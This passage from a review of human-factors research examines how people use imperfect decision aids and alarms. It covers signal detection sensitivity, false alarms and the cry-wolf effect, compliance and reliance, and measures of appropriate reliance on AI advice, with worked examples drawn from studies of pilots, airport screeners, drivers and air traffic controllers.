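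The most important assumption is that the person and the aid make their errors independently. If both struggle with the same blurred images, she learns less from the aid's answer and gains less from using it. Meyer and Kuchar also assume bell curves of equal width, and that an alarm does not change how well the person sees. The supplement to a later experiment, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, adds that the approximation holds when the aid's threshold is the best one for the pair, and gives an exact formula for any threshold. For an aid with a sensitivity of 2.0 that makes false alarms and misses at the same rate, the exact answer is 2.27, so the approximation is good here. The approximation fails when one sensitivity is less than 0.3 times the other, because it then gives a result worse than the better detector alone, which is impossible for a person who uses the advice perfectly.

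Combining a person with an aid helps most when the two are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar found that two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 could reach 1.3 together, but a person with a sensitivity of 1 could raise an aid's sensitivity only from 2 to 2.06. Small mistakes in weighing the aid's advice can wipe out a gain that small. The pair does worse than the person alone when she gives a poor aid too much weight, and worse than the aid alone when she gives an excellent aid too little.

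*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes from a probability analysis that considering an aid's advice case by case helps only if users can recognise when the aid or they themselves are likely to be wrong. Otherwise they would do better to accept all of the advice or none of it.

### How far people fall short

People get much less from a good aid than they could. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants, who judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or orange. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers told participants the aid's accuracy, let them practise, and gave them feedback after every image.

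The aid raised participants' sensitivity by 0.54 on average, and their accuracy rose from about 84 per cent to about 90 per cent. But they would have got 93 per cent by copying the aid, and about 95 per cent by combining its advice with their own judgment as well as possible. Their sensitivity was 0.69 below that of this best strategy, and 0.29 below what they would have achieved by leaving every decision to either the participant or the aid, whichever was better. They still did better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed.

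Bartlett and McCarley prefer the explanation that participants moved their own thresholds in the right direction after each piece of advice, but only about half as far as they should have. Another explanation fitted the data equally well. In that one, each person deferred to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, and that share varied widely between people. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment made no clear difference.

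As aids become more reliable, people fall further short of making the best possible use of them. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time did not. Yet people came closest to the best possible use of the 60 per cent aid, because giving it little weight was nearly correct. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, confirmed that performance fell furthest below the optimum with the most reliable aid, and also when the task was hardest. The students in Dzindolet's experiments showed the same poor resolution.

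Distrust of machines might explain part of the shortfall. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people paired with an aid used their combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. The difference could instead arise because two people can discuss a case and say how sure they are.

These experiments mostly measure how well people use advice when both answers are common, so they provide less evidence about rare dangers. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett did vary how common targets were. Their aid improved people's sensitivity but slowed them down, and the results depended heavily on the order in which people used the displays.

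### Are aids below 70 per cent worse than none?

Researchers often repeat that an aid must be right at least 70 per cent of the time to be better than no aid. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid. They then fitted a straight line relating those scores to the aid's reliability. The line changed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

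Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012). The agency wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided people, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line now crossed zero benefit at 65 per cent reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent.

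The evidence is weaker than even that interval suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. The evidence supports the claim that more reliable aids help more, but not a cut-off at 70 per cent.

A universal reliability cut-off for useful aids is unlikely, because an aid's usefulness depends on how well the person would do alone. Reliability, measured as the share of right answers, also depends on the base rate, or how often dangers occur. If 10 of 1,000 events were dangerous, an alarm that never sounded would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless.

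The FAA analysts had a similar problem. Their conflict-prediction tool passed the 65 per cent mark when they counted the pairs of aircraft it correctly did not flag, but failed when they left those pairs out. Leaving out the equivalent cases would lower the score of the low-threshold aid in the table from 95 per cent to 16 per cent. The share of alarms that are true avoids this ambiguity, but Rein and colleagues found that it did not predict how much an aid helped in the 12 studies. The studies differed so much in their tasks and participants that the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

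In theory, a weak aid cannot hurt someone who gives it the right weight, so any harm in practice must come from people giving it too much weight or losing time and attention to it. Both happen. Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments in which people kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the state of the system. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes into two categories. The students answered more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid. A designer can therefore expect a poor aid to cause some harm, but would have to test it on the actual task to learn how much.

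### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary alarm discards information because it responds the same way to strong and borderline evidence. A likelihood alarm has several levels that indicate how strong the evidence is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, built both kinds for a simulated security checkpoint where 30 per cent of bags contained a forbidden item. For every 100 bags, the messages from the least reliable aid, which was right 70 per cent of the time, were distributed as follows.

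| Alarm | Message | Bags with an item | Bags without | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Danger | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| Binary | Safe | 9 | 49 | 16% |
| Likelihood | Danger | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Likelihood | Warning | 12 | 17 | 41% |
| Likelihood | Possible safe | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Likelihood | Safe | 2 | 21 | 9% |

If both errors are equally serious and the screener goes only by the message, she has no reason to prefer stopping a bag to letting it pass when the binary alarm shows "Danger". With the likelihood alarm, she should stop the bag at "Danger" and let it pass at "Warning". If a miss is five times as bad as a needless search, she should stop bags at every message except "Safe". With the binary alarm, she would pass every bag marked as safe, including seven more with forbidden items than she would pass with the likelihood alarm.

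Experiments have not shown that people reliably benefit from graded alarms. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested four-level alarms on only six students, who completed about 8,000 trials. According to Schuler, the alarms improved performance only when the students' other task, tracking a target, was difficult. Bartlett and McCarley list five later studies that favoured graded alarms and two that found no benefit.

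Their own experiments are among the larger tests. In two of the three, the aid gave its answer along with a number for the strength of its evidence, and participants knew that a higher number meant the answer was more likely to be right. The 40 participants in the first experiment, who saw these numbers, gained 0.48 in sensitivity from the aid, while the 37 in the second, who saw only "blue" or "orange", gained 0.55. Chance could easily explain the difference. Participants seem to have ignored the numbers, although a simple rule such as deferring to the aid when its number was high would have helped them. A figure like "2.14" may have been too abstract, since the researchers did not explain how the numbers related to the chance of an error.

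Zhou used words and colours instead, and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of alarm when the aid was right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, people did worse with the likelihood alarm, and their sensitivity was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. Zhou concludes that designers should match the amount of detail in an alarm to the aid's reliability, but the study had only 18 participants, six at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid. People often do worse than a good aid even when they can see its advice, so the exclusion may have removed some of the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

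## How false alarms and misses change people's responses

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms, or stop responding, even though some of those alarms are true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz devoted a book to it in 1983. False alarms are frequent in many workplaces, which Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, attribute to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible.

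People can be right to ignore alarms if enough of them are false, but they often do so inefficiently. In experiments published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that people tended to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering about three-quarters of them if three-quarters were true. In that case, if all the alarms sound alike and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, someone who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who answers three-quarters of them at random is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching makes more sense if people have other evidence about which alarms are true.

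Along with their experience of false alarms, people's beliefs about the error rate must affect how they respond, because a reassuring rumour counteracted the effect of false alarms in the 1995 study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alarm system also gives its user information when it stays silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, therefore distinguished two responses in papers published in 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting when the aid raises an alarm. Reliance on silence means neither acting nor checking because the aid is silent. Meyer and many later authors simply call this "reliance".

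If people respond sensibly, false alarms should make them comply less with alarms, because each alarm is less likely to be true, and misses should make them rely less on silence, because silence is less likely to mean that nothing is wrong. For example, a baggage screener whose machine often flags harmless bags but never misses a bomb should doubt its alarms and trust its silence completely.

Wiczorek and Meyer measure both responses by how far the aid's message moves a person's own threshold, which they calculate as:

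*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

A person with a *c* of 0 favours neither answer, and a lower *c* means the person reports a danger more readily. Compliance is *c* without the aid minus *c* after an alarm. Reliance on silence is *c* after an all-clear minus *c* without the aid. For example, a woman with 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms without the aid has a *c* of 0. If she has 95 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms when the aid raises an alarm, her *c* in those cases is −0.82 and her compliance is 0.82. Many experiments use less direct measures, such as how quickly people answer an alarm or how well they do another job while the aid is silent.

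### Do false alarms damage both responses?

The first tests of Meyer's prediction used a simulated drone. Pilots steered it, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges, while an aid sounded an alert when it detected a system failure. Dixon and Wickens found in 2006 that misses made pilots rely less on the aid's silence but did not reduce their response to alerts, as predicted. False alarms seemed to reduce both, but the evidence for this overlap was weak, and Dixon and Wickens described the two responses as relatively independent.

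In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking to a similar task. Some pilots had an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time and erred towards false alarms, and others had an equally reliable aid that erred towards misses. Frequent false alarms led pilots to look at the gauges more and at their other tasks less, which one would expect instead from pilots worried about misses.

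*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reported a stronger test, because pilots in the earlier experiments had typically seen only two or three errors of a kind. In this test, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On each 30-second trial, they had to work out from two numbers whether the gauge had left its safe range. After practice, the gauge failed on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, one had an aid that made 32 false alarms, and one had an aid that made 32 misses.

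| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
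| Sensitivity (*d′*) in detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they agreed with it less often when it was silent and tracked the target less well, because they were watching the gauge.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to answer true alarms as students with the perfect aid. They also tracked the target poorly in the seconds before any alarm or failure, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 in the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce people's reliance on an aid's silence as well as their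 compliance with its alarms.

The evidence for this second effect is less clear than it looks. When the aid was correctly silent, students in the false-alarm group agreed with it 92 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as those with the perfect aid. Only their tracking suggests that they doubted the silence, and there is another possible reason for that. The aid raised an alarm on nine trials in ten, and more than four in ten of those alarms were false, so a sensible student would have worked out the safe range in advance to be ready to check the alarm. Doing so would have taken attention from tracking even if the student was certain that silence meant safety.

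Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but doubt it because the group responded slowly. But people who must check an alarm will usually respond more slowly than people who can obey it without checking, even if they have prepared. The practical harm is the same under either explanation, because frequent false alarms took attention from the other task both during and between alarms.

The cry-wolf effect also does not describe the group's mistakes well. The agreement rates imply that students with the false-alarm-prone aid made about 15 errors in 80 trials and those with the miss-prone aid about 9. Roughly 11 of the 15 came from accepting false alarms and about 3 from rejecting true ones. Students in the false-alarm group had become slow to believe the aid but still believed it too often, much as the Fort Sill students did with the aid that never missed a soldier. Each group had only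 eight students, and the researchers dropped one from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking.

### One kind of trust or two

If either type of error can affect both responses, people may have a single trust in the aid that any error can lower. Stephen Rice tested this in 2009 by having people search aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55 and 100 per cent reliable. False alarms reduced compliance a good deal and reliance on silence somewhat less. Misses had a large effect on reliance on silence and a smaller one on compliance. Rice concluded that each type of error mainly affects one response but also has a general effect on both, so people seem to distinguish an aid's alarms from its silence only imperfectly.

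This differs from Dixon and colleagues' result that only false alarms affected both responses. They suggest that false alarms are more noticeable, because a person who checks one sees the error at once but may discover a miss only later, if at all. Rice and McCarley (2011) found some support for this, because the difference between the effects of the two errors shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. But false alarms have also reduced reliance on the all-clear when it was as visible as the alarm and people learned after every answer whether they were right. Noticeability therefore cannot fully explain the difference, unless people pay more attention to alarms even when both messages are equally easy to see.

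People may also be more afraid of overlooking a danger than of acting needlessly. Anything that lowers their confidence in the aid would then make them check even when it is silent. Gérard and Manzey reported results in 2010 that fit this idea. Reducing the share of true alarms from 90 to 70 per cent lowered compliance by about a quarter, and reducing the share of correct silences from 98 to 93 per cent lowered reliance on silence by about as much. Per percentage point, misses had about four times the effect of false alarms, so whether false alarms are worse depends on how one compares the two.

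Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can explain the effect of errors on behaviour only if the operator has an obvious choice about whether to depend on the aid and risks something by doing so. This follows from Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires vulnerability. It is also a reason for caution about laboratory results, because students who can lose only a few points have little at risk. A student may ignore an alarm because checking it is a nuisance, rather than because of any attitude towards the machine.

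### Errors on easy cases

How obvious an error is to the user may matter more than whether it is a false alarm or a miss. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites work on this by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), who had people look for targets with an aid's help. In their first experiment, the aid missed either only targets that were easy to see or only targets that were hard to see. In the second, they varied both the difficulty of the cases and the type of error.

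Errors on easy cases did the most harm. These errors made people trust the aid less and disagree with it more, even on difficult cases, where people most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

People may assume that a machine that fails at an easy task will do worse at a hard one. This is often a fair inference about another person, but the tasks that are hard for a program can differ from those that are hard for people. A scanner might miss a large knife lying at an odd angle and still detect small ones that people miss. If so, an obvious error on an easy case is weak evidence of how useful the aid is on hard ones, and its user would do better to look at its results on those.

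The finding may also help explain why false alarms and misses do not have consistent effects. In many tasks, people can easily recognise a false alarm because the aid has shown them where to look, but they would have to search the whole scene to discover a miss. An experiment that compares false alarms with misses in such a task is partly comparing errors that are easy to recognise with errors that are hard to recognise.

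### When people go on answering

Some experiments find no cry-wolf effect. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave 60 students a simulated mining job. The students earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving drill, and could earn another 100 by switching to a hidden window when a cart was ready. An alarm signalled when to look. Its four versions had the same sensitivity (2.32) but different thresholds. The version with the highest threshold detected 67 per cent of ready carts and had a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, while the one with the lowest detected 91 per cent and had a false alarm rate of 15 per cent.

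The students answered about 97 per cent of alarms, with no reliable difference between the versions. All four groups also looked about equally often when no alarm had sounded, although some aids missed far more carts than others. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that the students paid attention only to how often the alarm sounded. More precisely, the students looked more often when there were more alarms because they answered nearly all of them.

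That was a good policy. If a look took two seconds, the student lost six minerals of drilling, so it was worth looking whenever the chance of a ready cart was above about 6 per cent. The alarms were right more often than not in every group. The experiment therefore shows that people keep responding when a false alarm costs them almost nothing, but it cannot show whether they would notice the false alarm rate if it mattered. Zuniga and colleagues plan to raise the cost of looking for this reason. (They also swap the terms "compliance" and "reliance" when describing the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, so readers should check which response an author means.)

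Pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* complied less when there were more false alerts but did better at their other task, whereas tracking in the Illinois experiment got worse with more false alarms. Meyer's distinction offers an explanation. Lowering an aid's threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so pilots who understand this can safely look away while the aid is silent.

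Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts during real work at five facilities, and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often.

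Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were watching the radar and using the alert as a backup. A false alert therefore gave them little new information. But the study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect, and the facilities may have differed in traffic and training as well as in their rates of false alerts.

Unanswered alerts are not good evidence of the effect either. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances in centres handling en route traffic, and 44 per cent in those handling traffic near airports. But they based these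 estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so the figures cannot also show that controllers ignored only nuisance alerts.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa. It warns that controllers may start to ignore a system's alerts if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as its other alarms.

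### Hazard warnings for drivers

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of people ignoring warnings, but the false alarms in that case were introduced along with other changes. The study showed drivers short dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and drivers had to decide as quickly as possible whether it was on the left or the right. Three beeps sounded at times ranging from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after, and a fifth of the trials had no beeps. The beeps helped at every timing, and the earliest ones sped up responses by about 400 milliseconds, so drivers evidently tolerated missed and badly timed warnings.

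In the second experiment, another 48 drivers watched videos, only half of which contained a hazard. One group heard beeps with 80 per cent of the hazards and 20 per cent of the safe videos, while the other heard them with half of each. This time the beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately, and a Bayesian analysis favoured their having no effect. Song and Wolfe infer that drivers ignore warnings once some are false alarms.

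The second group was right to ignore the beeps, which were equally common with and without a hazard and so carried no information. The first group had more to gain from them. These drivers were already good at the task, so an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time could add little to their accuracy. But it might have made them faster, since responses averaged 1.67 seconds in the second experiment, compared with 0.28 seconds in the equivalent condition of the first.

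The two experiments differed in whether the warnings gave false alarms and, as Song and Wolfe acknowledge, in how common hazards were. When every video contains a hazard, drivers can take a beep as the signal to choose a side and respond on slight evidence, but when half the videos are safe, they have to decide whether there is a hazard at all. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping hazards in half the videos and using warnings that miss some hazards but never give false alarms.

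Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms before they ignore the system. Their drivers received at least 20, whereas drivers received eight or fewer per session in several earlier simulator experiments where imperfect warnings did help. The same limit seems unlikely to apply everywhere, because students in Dixon and colleagues' study received 32 false alarms and still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms. Those students had a difficult gauge to read, so the alarms were useful to them.

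People's responses also seem to depend on whether they can see the reason for a warning. Song and Wolfe cite research by Lees and Lee that distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary ones. If a car warns of a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the driver did not need the warning but can see what caused it. Unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than alarms with no apparent cause. People in the Fort Sill studies also trusted an aid more when they knew why it might err.

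### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the alarms were to check. Zuniga's students could check an alarm with a quick look and answered nearly all of them, while the Illinois students had to read an awkward gauge and became slow to respond. The rule for acting on uncertain alarms predicts this, since each false alarm is a bigger burden when checking is hard. Air traffic controllers already have the evidence in front of them, so checking takes little extra effort.

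The way researchers change the number of false alarms matters too. Some lower the alarm threshold of an equally sensitive aid, so misses fall as false alarms rise. Others compare an aid that makes only false alarms with one that makes only misses. This makes the effect of each error easier to see, but such aids are unlike most real equipment. In nearly all the drone and gauge experiments, dangers also occurred far more often than they would for a real operator, so participants had plenty of true alarms to keep them interested.

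A questionnaire about trust in "the system" may hide opposite changes. If a lower alarm threshold makes a person trust alarms less and silence more, her overall rating could stay the same even though she now uses the aid quite differently. An unchanged rating is therefore consistent with both Meyer's prediction and the idea that people simply count errors.

### Telling people the false alarm rate

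That ambiguity affects a sonar experiment by Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They asked 70 adults to find mines in images of the seafloor, half of which contained one. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Each participant used the aid at two thresholds, and it was right 83 per cent of the time at both. Before each block, the researchers told half the participants the aid's false alarm rate.

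| For every 100 images | Lower false alarm rate | Higher false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 87% | 79% |
| Share of silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

Doubling the false alarms did not change trust in the aid. Total errors were the same at both settings, and participants received no feedback during these blocks, so they may not have recognised many of the false alarms. Even with feedback, they would have found 79 per cent of the alarms to be true, well above the 56 per cent in the Illinois experiment.

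Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more at both threshold settings. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so, while informed participants hardly changed between settings. Since mines were equally common in both blocks, Knocton and colleagues reasonably regard this steadiness as an advantage.

But the information did not help people find mines. Participants were right on about 81 or 82 per cent of images with the aid, compared with 84 per cent in a late block without it. Meyer and Kuchar's formula suggests that participants and the aid together could have reached about 90 per cent if their errors were independent. Participants trusted the aid more but did not measurably benefit from it, so the study does not show that their trust became more appropriate.

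The wording of the information may be part of the reason. According to the script, the aid would raise false alarms on 12 or 24 per cent of "the trials", but these were percentages of the images without mines. The rates were 6 and 12 per cent of all images. The printed version also stated that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it detected more. This may be only a slip in the published text. If participants heard it, they were misinformed about the trade-off, and any rise in trust came from being given information rather than from understanding the aid.

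Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people what share of alarms are true. This would be more useful where dangers are rare, because most alarms can then be false even when the false alarm rate is low. People would also need to know how often there is no danger when the alarm is silent.

Feedback on each decision is another way to inform people. Wiczorek and Meyer tested it with 80 students who sorted products with one of two aids. One aid was better than the students, at 90 per cent correct, and the other was worse, at 70 per cent. Feedback increased the students' trust in the better aid, their use of it and their performance. It did not stop students from using the worse aid, which Wiczorek and Meyer class as misuse. Some use of a weaker aid can be sensible because it still adds information, but by Meyer and Kuchar's formula, it could have raised these students' sensitivity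 only from about 1.7 to 1.8.

### Alarms in the wrong place

A false alarm can also do harm by drawing attention away from a real danger. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied this with professional airport screeners and included 99 of them in the analysis. The screeners searched 534 X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. An aid that detected only explosives drew a red frame around suspicious areas. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 mistaken alarms.

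The three groups differed only in where those 32 alarms appeared. In one group, all of them were on harmless bags. In another, all of them were miscues, meaning alarms on bags that had a gun or a knife somewhere outside the frame. The last group had 16 of each kind. Screeners knew that a mistaken alarm could appear on a bag with a weapon elsewhere in it.

Both groups that had miscues missed more knives than the group that had none, by about 8 percentage points. The groups found bombs equally well, at 90 to 93 per cent. Stated trust was similarly low in all three groups, at about 3 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

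Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may stop searching after they have dealt with the marked area. A screener who correctly decides that this area contains no explosive has resolved the alarm but still needs to search the rest of the bag. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The group with both kinds of mistaken alarm had half as many miscues as the group with only miscues, so one would expect it to miss about half as many knives, but it did no better. Perhaps the mixture made it harder to learn what a mistaken alarm meant, as the researchers propose.

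In the group with only miscues, every bag the aid marked with a red frame contained something forbidden. If screeners had stopped every marked bag, they would have caught every knife in those bags, including any they did not see. Instead, the screeners judged whether the aid was right about explosives and sometimes let marked bags through. Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every marked bag to a second search and still inspect the images for anything the aid has missed. In the group whose mistaken alarms were all on harmless bags, this would have meant searching 32 of the 406 harmless bags needlessly.

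## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

To judge whether people rely on an aid appropriately, researchers need to know what people did with its advice, whether the advice was right, and what they would have done without it. Each of the usual measures leaves out at least one of these. Trust ratings, for example, did not show which groups of airport screeners were missing more knives.

### What the common measures miss

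The most cited trust questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. According to Ranes and colleagues, people rate statements about trust and distrust on a seven-point scale, and researchers either combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The checklist measures a person's attitude to the whole system, so it cannot show which pieces of advice they followed.

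*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Sixteen reported how often the final decision was right. Eight reported agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and eight reported switching, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Agreement includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Switching excludes those cases but counts changes for the worse and changes for the better equally. Final accuracy measures only the result, so someone who blindly follows a good aid can score well on it.

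In an invented example, four people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions before and after seeing an aid's answers. Each person is right on 60 at first, and the aid is right on 80. Each person's first answers match the aid's on 60 questions. The shared answer is right on 50 of these, and no one changes any of them. On the other 40 questions, the aid is right on 30 and the person on 10.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan |
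|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted, out of 30 | 21 | 27 | 17 | 15 |
| Wrong advice resisted, out of 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Final answers that match the aid's | 87 | 87 | 87 | 75 |
| Answers switched | 27 | 27 | 27 | 15 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 | 87 | 67 | 75 |

Ann, Ben and Cara agree with the aid equally often and switch equally often, but Ben gets 20 more answers right than Cara. Ann and Dan are equally accurate, but Ann accepts most of the wrong advice, while Dan rejects half of the correct advice.

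### Two rates instead of one

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these faults by asking people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she adopts the advice;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

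Ann's rates are 70 per cent (21 out of 30) and 40 per cent (4 out of 10). Her 87 per cent agreement with the aid does not show either rate.

Earlier studies often calculated how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, without asking for their answers before showing the advice. By that method, Ann rejected wrong advice in only 4 of 20 cases. But in 10 of those 20 she had already made the same mistake, so the aid did not mislead her in those cases. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, because a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis on an AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway. Dzindolet's misuse index has a related weakness, because it rises whenever an aid influences its user.

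Neither rate is very informative without the other. Someone who followed the aid on a random 70 per cent of disagreements would adopt 70 per cent of the correct advice and resist 30 per cent of the wrong advice. The two rates would add up to 100, as they would however often the person followed the aid at random. Ann's rates add up to 110, so she accepts correct advice only ten percentage points more often than wrong advice. Ben's add up to 190, so his difference is 90 points.

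The same calculation casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' own conclusions. They asked people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and gave 100 of the participants AI advice without explanations. These participants resisted 72 per cent of the wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise it. But they followed only about 30 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 28 per cent of the wrong advice, so they seem to have been unable to tell the two apart. The task was very hard, since participants were right on only 55.5 per cent of the reviews by themselves.

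Each participant's rates also depended on very few reviews. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, which gave each participant roughly four chances to adopt correct advice and four to resist wrong advice. Averages over 100 people are fairly stable, but four cases are too few to estimate any one person's rate with much precision.

Asking people for a first answer before showing them advice may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People may be less willing to give up an answer they have committed to, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the adoption of correct advice in their experiment. They suggest that researchers could instead predict first answers from the answers of people who worked without AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used the two-step procedure, so most of this evidence may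 understate how readily people follow advice that is on the screen from the start, as it often is at work.

The two rates also leave out every case in which the person and the aid agree at first, which is 60 of Ann's 100. An aid that confirms a wrong answer may stop its user from looking further, and neither rate would show it. Cabitza and colleagues' scheme covers all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but its labels can confuse readers who know the other schemes. When someone who was wrong adopts correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance".

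Separate rates for correct and wrong advice have limits, but they are much more informative than one score. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also divides its overall score into cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

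How high the rates need to be depends on the task. A person does better than the aid alone if she rejects more wrong advice than correct advice. Ann rejects 4 pieces of wrong advice and 9 pieces of correct advice, so she gets 5 fewer answers right than the aid. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is too strict when the aid is right in every disagreement, because even a person who always follows it can only match its accuracy.

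### How often people rely, and on which cases

Ann does worse than the aid alone, which suggests she follows it too little, but she accepts six of its ten wrong answers, which suggests she follows it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same apparent contradiction in published experiments. They resolve it by separating how often people follow an aid from how well they choose when to follow it.

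The reliance level can be defined as the probability that a person goes with the aid's answer when it differs from their own. The person's choices can then be compared with those of an imagined rational decision maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the likelier one.

Suppose Ann's questions are about documents, and that 27 of the 40 disagreements involve short documents and 13 involve long ones. The aid is right on 26 of the short ones but only 4 of the long ones. The rational decision maker would follow the aid on the short documents and keep Ann's answer on the long ones. This would give 35 right answers in the 40 disagreements and 85 overall, compared with 80 overall from always following the aid.

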